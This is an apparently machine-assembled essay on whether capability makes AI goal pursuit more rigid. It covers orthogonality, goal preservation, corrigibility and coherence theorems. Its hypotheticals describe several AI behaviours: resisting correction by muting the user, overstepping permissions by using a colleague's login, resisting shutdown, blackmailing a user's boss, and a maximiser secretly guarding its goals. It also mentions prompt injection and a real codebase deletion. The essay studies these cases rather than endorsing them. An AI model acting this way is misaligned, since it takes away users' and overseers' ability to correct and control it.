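# Does broader capability make objective pursuit less rigid or more rigid?

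## What does it mean to pursue an objective rigidly?

An AI system pursues an objective when it chooses actions because they help bring about some outcome, such as winning a game or finishing a piece of software. Researchers and philosophers who study AI safety disagree about how this pursuit changes as systems become more capable. On one view, a system with a broad understanding of the world could not devote itself to a single narrow goal, because it would recognize when the goal was pointless or when something else mattered more. On the opposing view, greater capability makes the pursuit more rigid, because a better planner wastes less effort, contradicts itself less often and finds more ways around obstacles, whether or not its goal is sensible.

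The standard example in this dispute is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, "whose sole goal is something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. If its makers set such a goal by mistake, the machine might turn first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom argued that it would resist any attempt to change its goal, because an agent that wants X has no reason to rewrite itself to want Y if it foresees that this would make X less likely. The argument assumes a definite and clearly identifiable top goal, which Bostrom thought humans might not have. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea into the orthogonality thesis,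 that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

The paperclip maximiser is rigid in every way at once. It never drifts from making paperclips, gives no weight to anything else, chooses consistently, refuses correction and takes what it needs without permission. Real systems can have some of these traits without the others, and a finding about one trait may not apply to the rest.

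### Agents, rewards and language models

Researchers do not agree on how to define an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Most uses of the term involve a loop in which the system observes something, acts, and observes the result before acting again.

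Reinforcement learning is the classic way to train such a system. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) describes a simple case in which an agent moves cell by cell across a grid, earns a reward on reaching a goal cell, and can never climb out of a pit once it falls in. The reward shapes the policy during training, but the trained agent does not necessarily aim at what earned the reward. To adapt one of the paper's examples, if the goal cell was usually in the upper half of the training grids, the agent may have learnt little more than to go up.

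A language model is a program that learns to continue text. It is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build a language model in stages. Pre-training on an enormous body of text and other data produces a base model with wide knowledge. Post-training then refines it, partly through further training on selected examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which may reward outputs that people prefer or answers that can be checked for correctness, as in mathematics and programming. To turn the model into an agent, developers add scaffolding, which is software that connects it to tools such as a memory and a web browser. The user states a goal in ordinary language, the model writes a command, the scaffolding runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes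 the next command.

The behavior of such an agent therefore has at least two sources, the instruction it was given and the habits it acquired in post-training. Those habits may include asking before acting, or finishing the task almost regardless of the consequences.

### Capability, generality and size

The two sides of the dispute often have different quantities in mind. Capability is how well a system performs the tasks it attempts, while generality is how wide a range of tasks and situations it can handle. Someone can accept that a chess program is extremely capable and wholly devoted to winning at chess, and still doubt that a *general* intelligence could be so devoted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. It describes the car as having high autonomy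 and high intelligence, but a negligible risk of escaping control because its generality is low. The word "intelligence" tends to blur the distinction. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which combines capability and generality.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo distinguish capability from generality by plotting an agent's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, and the steepness of the curve's eventual fall represents its generality. Suppose two systems each solve five tasks out of ten, but one solves the five easiest and the other solves a mix of easy and hard ones. Their averages are equal, but a user can rely only on the first for any task up to a known difficulty. For this reason, Dhar,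 Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that an average score alone cannot distinguish systems with quite different profiles. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their curve does not show whether the tasks come from very different areas. The argument about narrow goals needs a notion of generality that includes this breadth, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes as operating effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks.

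Many studies measure neither capability nor rigidity directly and instead compare models by size, meaning the number of parameters. Among models that one developer releases together, the larger is usually more capable, but size is a less reliable guide across developers and years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, and less to size alone. It also describes distillation, in which a small model gains abilities beyond what its size would suggest by learning from the outputs of a stronger one. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), capability per parameter has doubled roughly every three and a half months, so that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. That improvement applies to skills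 such as reasoning and following instructions. Storing facts still requires parameters, so size remains a fair guide to how much obscure knowledge a model holds, but a much poorer guide to how well it plans.

### Five senses of "rigid"

Suppose a user gives an agent a browser and a payment card and tells it to book the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on a certain Friday.

Persistence means keeping to the same goal over time and under pressure. Suppose an agent is booking a flight, and halfway through, the airline's site opens a long questionnaire about holiday plans, with hotel offers attached. A persistent agent gets past the questionnaire and returns to the fares, whereas one that spends the next hour comparing hotels has drifted. Lassiter and Bent use "agent drift" more broadly, for a progressive departure from original behaviour, performance, decision-making or intent. This broad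 usage can mislead, because an agent's performance may decay while its goal stays the same. For example, an agent that misreads the calendar and books the wrong Friday has failed at its goal without abandoning it. Bostrom also points out that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more, so moving to another search site is not a sign of drift. We can judge persistence by checking whether the agent's actions after the distraction still serve the goal of booking the flight.

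Next the agent finds that the cheapest fare saves two euros over the second cheapest but involves a night on an airport floor. If the agent is single-minded, serving one objective and giving no weight to anything else, it buys that ticket. A tester can check this by gradually making the cheapest flight less convenient, adding a second night and then a missed meeting, and seeing when, if ever, the agent chooses another flight. If it does, it was giving weight to something besides price. But the agent may have taken "cheapest" to mean the cheapest flight that a sensible traveller would accept, and be single-minded about that. One can redescribe almost any compromise as single-minded pursuit of some richer objective, so the test is informative only if the tester fixes the objective beforehand.

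The agent now has to choose between two tickets, one for 120 euros without a suitcase and one for 135 euros with a suitcase. When the site offers to take 15 euros off for leaving out the suitcase, the agent picks the cheaper ticket. When the page reloads and the site offers to add a suitcase for 15 euros, the agent picks the more expensive one. Only the wording has changed. Preference coherence means that one ranking, or one utility function (a rule that gives preferred outcomes higher numbers), can describe all of an agent's choices. No strict ranking fits this pair of choices. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A would also be incoherent.

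Lassiter and Bent describe a related measure, prompt robustness, which divides an agent's success rate on reworded instructions by its success rate on the originals and caps the result at one. An agent that completes 70 tasks in 100 under either wording scores one even if they are not the same 70, so a steady success rate does not establish that the agent's preferences are steady. An agent can also be coherent while caring about several things. One that will always pay up to ten euros to save an hour of travel, and never more, weighs price against time without contradicting itself.

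Suppose that before the agent pays for the ticket, the user writes that the meeting is off and tells it to stop. An agent is open to correction if it gives up or changes a goal when someone with authority tells it to. An agent that buys the ticket anyway resists correction, and one that first mutes the user's messages resists it more strongly. Everitt and colleagues list two separate problems: making an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it, and making one that cooperates when people try to fix a mistake in it, a property known as corrigibility. Designers want both, and the two are compatible as long as the agent distinguishes who is speaking. If the instruction to stop had come from text that a stranger planted on a web page, a trick called prompt injection, dropping the booking would have shown weak persistence and a security flaw. A tester must therefore check that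 the message reached the agent and came from someone entitled to send it.

The booking is probably an instrumental goal, something the agent pursues only as a means. If its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is to do what the user asks, it could protect that goal as rigidly as Bostrom's machine protects its goal of making paperclips and still cancel the booking at once. An agent's willingness to drop a task is therefore good evidence of how rigidly it pursues that task, but much weaker evidence of how rigidly it pursues the final goal the task serves.

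Suppose instead that no cancellation arrives, and that the lowest fare is on a site the user's employer blocks. The agent can report the problem or take the best fare it can find elsewhere. It oversteps if it exceeds its permissions to finish the task, for example by using a colleague's saved login to get around the block. A convincing example of overstepping must show that the agent had notice of a limit and crossed it to finish the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, as an example of irreversible harm beyond what users had anticipated. That description leaves open whether the agent deleted the code to complete a task or by mistake, and only the first would be overstepping.

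An agent can have some of the five traits without the others. One agent might ignore the hotels and accept a night on the airport floor to save two euros, yet stop as soon as the user cancels. Another might spend an hour looking at hotels, choose differently each time the page reloads, and then return to the flight and use the colleague's login without permission. The first agent is more persistent and single-minded, but the second is more rigid in its refusal to let a limit stop it. The second agent's flexibility in other respects would not make me prefer it.

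### Why a trend across models does not settle the cause

Suppose a tester runs twenty language models on the booking task and finds that those with higher benchmark scores stop more promptly when the user cancels. Differences in training could explain this even if capability doesn't make agents more open to correction. The high scorers are mostly newer, and their developers may also have trained them harder to obey an instruction to stop. The opposite trend would be just as hard to interpret, because heavy reinforcement learning on programming tasks could raise a model's scores and, by rewarding completion, also teach it to push past limits.

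König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give the problem a formal shape. They call everything developers control in training the recipe, ψ, and define the effect of a change *a* on an outcome *y* as

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, for one and the same recipe. A comparison of published models hardly ever meets that condition. Models that differ in one respect differ in others, and some of those are confounders, factors that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. König and colleagues single out calendar time. Newer families of models need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score, which might be a triumph of better design, except that their training data has also come to resemble the benchmarks more closely.

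The same difficulty affects composite scores of capability. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, a study of forecasting, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) note that such a score varies together with release date, post-training, architecture and each provider's alignment practices. They partly address this by comparing two sizes of Llama-3.1, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. With these four models, a researcher can examine the effect of size at a fixed stage of training, and the effect of post-training at a fixed size. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) likewise bases its claim about scale on comparisons within families, where training data stays roughly constant, and treats the trend across families as only descriptive.

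Even a clean comparison within a model family isolates only size, which is one of several routes to capability. Developers can't change capability directly; they change the size, the data or the training, and capability changes as a result. The causal claim would be much stronger if several of these routes led to the same change in behaviour. Even then, a rise in overstepping among stronger models could reflect a new ability, with no change in how much weight they give to a limit, because an agent that cannot work out how to use a colleague's login will respect the block every time.

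## Does general intelligence rule out a fixed, narrow goal?

People who think the answer is no usually start from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from imagining intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so an intelligent agent is one that is good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. The thesis holds only "more or less" because a few combinations look unworkable. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a superintelligence whose final goal is to make paperclips.

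The natural objection is that such a mind would come to believe that making paperclips is pointless, and would then stop. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without an accompanying desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override any motivating beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain on every day of the week except Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, as Parfit thought, but the man could still be excellent at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays, which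 is the kind of skill the orthogonality thesis is about.

### Weak and strong versions of the thesis

Writers use "strong orthogonality" for claims that have little to do with each other. *Orthogonality Thesis*, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the weak claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. Yudkowsky's strong claim adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If an alien credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people could work out how to make a great many without any special insight, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. The example makes it plausible that *planning* for a silly goal is no harder than planning for a sensible one. But the people in the example want the money, so it gives no reason to think that any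 training process would produce a mind that wants the paperclips.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish weak and strong versions of the orthogonality thesis in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Under the weak version, almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal is workable in some environment. Under the strong version, almost any pairing is workable in every environment, including one full of powerful rivals.

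Even if a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed, narrow goal, it may be unlikely to have one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that readers can easily take the orthogonality thesis to mean that such an agent is about equally likely to have any set of motivations, when its defenders may mean only that very few combinations of intelligence and motivation are impossible. *General purpose intelligence*, which defends a slightly narrower thesis, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that if humans can build a human-level AI at all, they can build one with any goal. Neither is a claim about how likely any goal is. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that real training, self-modification and competition would not preserve arbitrary narrow goals, even if minds with such goals are logically possible. It predicts that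 these pressures would favour intelligence itself, but offers no assurance that the outcome would suit humans.

Bostrom claimed only that a superintelligence with a narrow goal is logically possible, and noted that it might still be hard in practice to give one a chosen goal. To show that general intelligence *rules out* a narrow goal, a critic has to show that no such agent could exist. Evidence that such agents would be rare or expensive does not show this, although it may matter more to someone deciding what to worry about.

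### Why an agent would guard its goal

A narrow goal could be possible and still not last. Bostrom's argument that a paperclip maximiser would resist a change of goal, known as the argument from goal-content integrity, comes down to one comparison. Suppose a machine with utility function *U*, which counts paperclips, considers replacing it with *V*, which counts thumbtacks. It will make the change only if

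E[*U* | adopt *V*] > E[*U* | keep *U*],

that is, only if it expects more paperclips after the change than without it. Both sides use *U* because the machine has not yet changed its goal and has no other standard to apply. A machine that cares about thumbtacks will usually make fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. The argument takes for granted that the agent has a utility function, which is what coherence theorems try to establish for capable agents in general.

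*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) claims that the argument fails even for a perfectly rational agent. An agent is irrational about means only if it has an end and fails to take the means to it. An agent that drops its goal no longer has that end, so it isn't irrational in this way. A defender of the argument can reply that the agent still has its old goal when it chooses to rewrite itself. If a paperclip maximizer deliberately makes itself love thumbtacks, it is choosing fewer paperclips while it still wants more. The paper's objection is stronger when the agent doesn't choose the change, as when its goal fades during reflection or further training alters it. An agent might take precautions against such changes too, but only if it foresaw them.

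The argument has a further gap if the agent has several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if staying switched on would help with one of an agent's goals, this does not show that the agent is likely to resist shutdown, because its other goals may weigh against resisting. The same holds for preserving a goal. A machine with the goals of making paperclips and remaining correctable by its makers has a reason to protect the first goal, but may have a better reason to let them edit it. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), Bostrom's replies to critics rely on the possibility of final goals that are both stable and overwhelming. The argument implies that an agent made single-minded by such a goal would also be persistent, but it does not show that capable agents are single-minded.

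### Whether reasoning about a goal would change it

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, contend that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They accept this for general intelligence, meaning the human kind and more of it. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself. They argue that the conclusion does not follow because the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

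Müller and Cannon argue that using general intelligence in both premises does not repair the argument, because orthogonality then looks false. Humans can think about their goals on ethical grounds and revise them, and a mind that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain should be able to do so too. They don't think using instrumental intelligence in both premises helps either. A program that plays Go superbly has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think all this would never arrive at "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". The line between the thoughts it can reach and those it cannot seems arbitrary to them.

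Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general who gives up a battle has only dropped an instrumental goal for a more important one, as a paperclip maximiser does when it closes an inefficient factory. She has not questioned the war itself. Their example of an adult who lets a child win at chess has the same weakness, since the adult presumably cared about the child's enjoyment all along. Müller and Cannon need a case in which someone rejects a final goal through reasoning. Their best candidate is human moral reflection, and people do seem to revise even their deepest aims. It is harder to say whether they do this by reasoning alone or because one thing they already cared about has outweighed another.

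Müller and Cannon challenge defenders of orthogonality to say where the process of reflecting on a goal, revising it and acting on the revision would stop. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might not do so, might never revise them, or might revise them and fail to act accordingly. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) considers each possibility in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He concedes that a superintelligence can reflect on its final goal, because by definition it has the cognitive abilities that humans have. He also concedes that it would act on a revised goal, because an AI's goal is what it acts towards. Whether it will reflect is an open question for Häggström. Humans seem more inclined than other animals to consider their lives, and one might extrapolate "wildly" to still cleverer minds, but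 the answer could depend on how designers build the system.

Häggström disputes the claim that reflection would change the goal. If something prompts a paperclip maximiser to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it will judge "better" by the number of paperclips. He responds in the same way to the claim that some thoughts are unreachable for a Go program. The program can consider the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means Go games won, the proposition is false, and a superintelligence is good at avoiding false beliefs. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the program may accept the proposition and still keep its goal, because reducing suffering is not part of that goal.

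Müller and Cannon's argument therefore supports the claim that a general agent can question its final goal, and makes it fairly plausible that it sometimes will. To show that it would give the goal up, they need a further premise about ethics, which Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. This premise is that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* takes this route, and puts the odds of moral realism, the first of these conditions, at about 85%. The argument still needs the other two, and the one about motivation looks especially doubtful, since people often do what they believe to be wrong. Bostrom adds that an agent might plan impeccably while lacking some faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Müller and Cannon could fairly answer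 that such an agent is not fully general.

If the Tall Order held, a paperclip maximiser would probably abandon paperclips, but it might not become more flexible. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which values only pleasure and the absence of pain. A superintelligence that acted on it would have strong reasons to convert matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

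The weakest part of Häggström's reply is his answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that if a machine did so, this would show that its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. By this reasoning, no agent can ever abandon a final goal for a better one, whatever it does. The flight-booking agent's compromises could be redescribed in the same way. Häggström admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

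### Understanding an aim and caring about it

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the paperclip story on different grounds. He thinks weighing conflicting aims is part of intelligence, so a machine that wrecked the world because someone had asked for paperclips would be stupid, however well engineered. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reports that critics made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that is told to make people happy and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. They answered that an AI that mistakes smiles for happiness is hardly intelligent.

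A paperclip maximiser would, however, weigh conflicting aims all the time. It would have to decide how much steel to use now and how much to save for new factories, and whether a faster machine was worth the extra breakdowns. It would judge these options only by how many paperclips they produced, but it would still have the ability Pinker has in mind. His objection works much better against stories in which disaster follows from a misunderstanding. If an agent's final goal is to do what its user means, reading people well will keep it from taking "as many paperclips as possible" literally, and greater capability makes it safer in this respect. In Bostrom's story, the makers have given the machine the wrong final goal, so it may understand exactly what they meant and have no reason to act on it.

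*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a forum post, extends the objection. It argues that general intelligence involves carrying ideas from one field to another, so a mind that could not ask "why am I doing this?" would have a blind spot with unknown effects on the rest of its thinking. Such a mind might lose a war to one without the blind spot. Commenters replied that a mind can understand a moral aim without caring about it. One asked whether the trouble with psychopaths is really that they are not smart enough to know that people dislike pain. The blind-spot argument would be more worrying for defenders of orthogonality if the maximiser had to avoid certain thoughts, but on Häggström's account it can think them all, and some just don't motivate it.

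### Intelligence that comes with values

Heylighen argues that intelligence cannot realistically be separated from values in a mind that has to cope with the real world. Such a mind faces the frame problem, which is that it cannot examine everything that might be relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. Open situations offer far more. Animals cope because evolution gave them values that direct their attention. Their eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the background, and an unpleasant taste is both a dislike and a prediction of illness. In Heylighen's view, knowledge and values evolved together, and a mind that tried to calculate everything from a single utility function would never finish.

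Heylighen then argues that language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing, which already mixes knowledge and values. This training makes decent continuations of a text more plausible than monstrous ones. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production may suggest better machines or new materials, but Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest using human flesh at zero.

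Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because programs play it better than any human without examining every sequence of moves. AlphaZero learned to estimate its chances of winning from a given position and searched mainly among the moves that looked promising, so it judged relevance by a single goal. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world, and that judgments learned there do not transfer to open ones. That seems right, and an agent in the open world would need to learn a vast number of judgments about what matters. But these can be judgments about what matters *to an outcome*, just as an estate agent can know which features of a house will attract a buyer without sharing the buyer's tastes.

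The claim about human writing also needs qualifying, because models learn from thrillers and court reports as well as from respectable advice, and so learn how unscrupulous people plan. Reinforcement learning then changes which continuations are likely. Heylighen acknowledges that a model trying to save its user's job might look for compromising material to blackmail the user's boss with, and relies on guardrails, meaning further training to refuse such things. This is hard to reconcile with assigning zero probability to anything so contrary to common decency.

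Heylighen also ridicules the idea that a machine could remove every obstacle to its goal, since those obstacles would include hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. But a rigid agent would only need to deal with the obstacles likely to arise, and people who want to switch it off would be among the most likely.

There is still good reason to think that a model trained mainly on human text will not be single-minded by default. Heylighen adds that forcing such a model to serve one utility function would make it less creative, and so worse even at its overriding objective. Heylighen gives no measurements of this loss, which could well differ between designing a factory and proving a theorem.

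### The cost of being able to serve any goal

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, reaches a related conclusion from how learning systems work. Orthogonality is easiest to picture in a machine with separate parts: a model of the world, a component that specifies the goal, and a planner that uses the model to search for actions that would achieve the goal. Changing the goal would give the same machine a different purpose. Many reinforcement learning agents aren't divided this way. In "model-free" training, reward shapes the policy directly, and the agent never builds a separate model of the world to plan with.

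This lets the agent act with little computation. It has in effect done its planning during training, so it chooses an action in a single pass through the network instead of searching among possible plans. It can exploit patterns that recur in its task, and it need not learn about anything that never affected its reward. However, its skills may be nearly useless for another goal. Millidge attributes this trade-off to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method outperforms every other on average across all possible problems. Preparing fully for any goal would take more resources than is practical, so real systems give up some of that readiness for efficiency.

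The existence claim requires only that, for each goal, there could be an intelligent agent that pursues it, not that one machine could exchange its goal for any other. Tying an agent's goal to its skills also doesn't make the agent less rigid. If anything, an agent whose goal is spread through everything it has learned will be harder to redirect than one whose goal is in a separate part that an engineer can replace.

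Millidge's argument is strongest against the expectation that a general system will have an arbitrary goal. If developers have to train broad competence and goals together, the tasks that produce the competence will also limit the goals. Language-model agents complicate this argument, since a user can give the same model thousands of different tasks in ordinary words. Developers have evidently found a practical way to make one system serve many assigned goals, though its habits in pursuing them may still be hard to separate from its skills. Neither Millidge nor Heylighen gives much reason to think that an agent that did end up with a narrow final goal would question or abandon it.

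### Maximisers that abandon their goal

However, a maximiser would sometimes give up its goal because doing so serves that goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser. The captor wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's source code. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the captor's goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Agreeing results in more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

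The left side of the inequality above is now larger. Häggström notes that this holds under causal and evidential decision theory, the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, which is more recent and controversial. Part of the motivation for functional decision theory is that others would have less reason to issue such ultimatums to an agent known to refuse them.

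Miller and colleagues give less exotic cases, based on promises. Suppose a machine would gain ten paperclips if Alice helped it, and it promises her a reward that costs it three. Once Alice has helped, paying her would only lose it three paperclips, so it will not pay. Alice foresees this and does not help, so the machine gains nothing. Now suppose the machine rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing five paperclips, and lets Alice see the change. It will now pay her, because breaking its promise would be worse for it than losing three paperclips. Alice therefore helps, and the machine ends up seven paperclips better off by its old standard, but only because it has started to care about something besides paperclips. Müller and Cannon supposed that a Go program could never reach certain thoughts, and one of them was that keeping a promise is better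 than breaking it. The maximiser in this example has a reason to make itself care about keeping promises.

Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence whose programmers are likely to turn it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but realises that it would break the promise once it was safe, and that they would know this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires, and later gives a third of the weight to the flourishing of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It also searches its own code for anything its earlier self might have hidden to change it back. The machine has become less single-minded, but it protects its new goals as carefully as a paperclip maximiser would protect its original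 goal.

These cases refute the claim that a rational agent would never have reason to change its final goal, and with it the strong thesis that any goal can last in any environment. They don't refute the weak thesis. They also depend on the reasoning behind goal preservation, since in each case the machine judges the change by the goal it is about to give up. None of them shows an agent recognising that its goal is pointless, which is what critics of the paperclip story wanted.

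An agent's behaviour can change completely while its goal stays the same. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Proving the conjecture may change everything it does, but not this underlying goal. *Value Convergence Through Rational Inquiry* argues that agents could come to share values through inquiry if their goals refer to properties they have yet to discover. An agent whose goal is to do whatever is truly good, for instance, would have much more to find out about what it wants than a paperclip maximiser would. It might revise its answer and its behaviour many times while keeping the same final goal.

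In the promise cases, greater capability can make a machine either more or less likely to change its goals. A machine needs some intelligence to see that others will not believe its promise and to work out which change of goal would reassure them, so a more intelligent machine may revise its goals where a simpler one would not. But the machine must also care how others will treat it, and they must be able to see at least part of its utility function. Miller and colleagues expect machines among many equally powerful rivals to give up almost all of their original goals to survive. They accept that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it could keep whatever goal it started with, because it would not need to reassure anyone.

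## Must a capable agent behave as if it maximised a single objective?

Bostrom's argument that an agent would guard its goal relies on comparing expected values of a utility function, so it applies only to agents whose choices some utility function describes. Coherence arguments are meant to show that capable agents will be like this. They rest on a theorem that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. They add the prediction that capable agents will meet these conditions, because agents that violate them are at a disadvantage. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat these arguments as one of two main reasons for expecting advanced systems to have goals. The other is that a system that competently pursues goals is well placed to carry out complex tasks.

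### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version of the mathematics in the 1940s. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability one. Write A ≽ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ≻ B if it strictly prefers A. There are four conditions:

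- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then a chance *p* of A and otherwise C is better than the same chance of B and otherwise C, whatever C is.

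An agent meets all four exactly when there is a utility function *U* such that

A ≽ B if and only if Σ *a*(*x*)*U*(*x*) ≥ Σ *b*(*x*)*U*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome *x*.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Suppose a traveller prefers a direct flight to one with a change, and prefers either to missing the trip. Let the direct flight have a utility of 1 and the missed trip a utility of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between the flight with a change and a gamble with an 80% chance of the direct flight and a 20% chance of no trip, the flight with a change has a utility of 0.8. These utilities also predict choices the traveller has not yet faced. For example, a 50% chance of the flight with a change, and otherwise no trip, has an expected utility of 0.4, so the traveller should prefer a 45% chance of the direct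 flight.

The numbers mean nothing beyond this. They would describe the same traveller if we doubled them all or added a million to each. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), where he says he has not shown that there is a separate thing called utility that people should pursue instead of everything else they want. The theorem also doesn't specify what happens inside the agent, which need not calculate anything. None of the four conditions mentions losses or competitors, so the claim that a capable agent will satisfy the conditions needs separate support.

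### How a violation can be costly

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. It starts with A and 100 in cash. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 1 each time, and the agent accepts every offer. It now has A again but only 97 in cash, and the trader can repeat the cycle. This is called a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy was better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. If it had refused every swap, it would still have A and 100 in cash.

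Violating independence can also leave an agent worse off. In Yudkowsky's adaptation of a choice problem named after the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires *U*($1m) > 0.9*U*($5m). The second requires 0.5*U*($1m) < 0.45*U*($5m), which simplifies to *U*($1m) < 0.9*U*($5m), the reverse of the first.

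A trader can exploit someone with both preferences by tossing a coin that ends the game half the time and otherwise lets the player collect either the certain million or the gamble on five million. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to switch from the million to the gamble. If the game continues, the player pays another penny to switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, the player would have been better off never switching. A player who foresaw the second payment would not make the first, so this pump works only on players who don't look ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed more elaborate pumps aimed at agents that know every offer in advance.

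Incoherent choices can also waste resources when there is no trader to exploit them. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child but refuses to pay $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people, buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000 unspent. Apart from complications with options too large to fit the budget, an administrator who saves as many lives as possible must act as if each life had a consistent price, because otherwise reallocating the same money would save more people.

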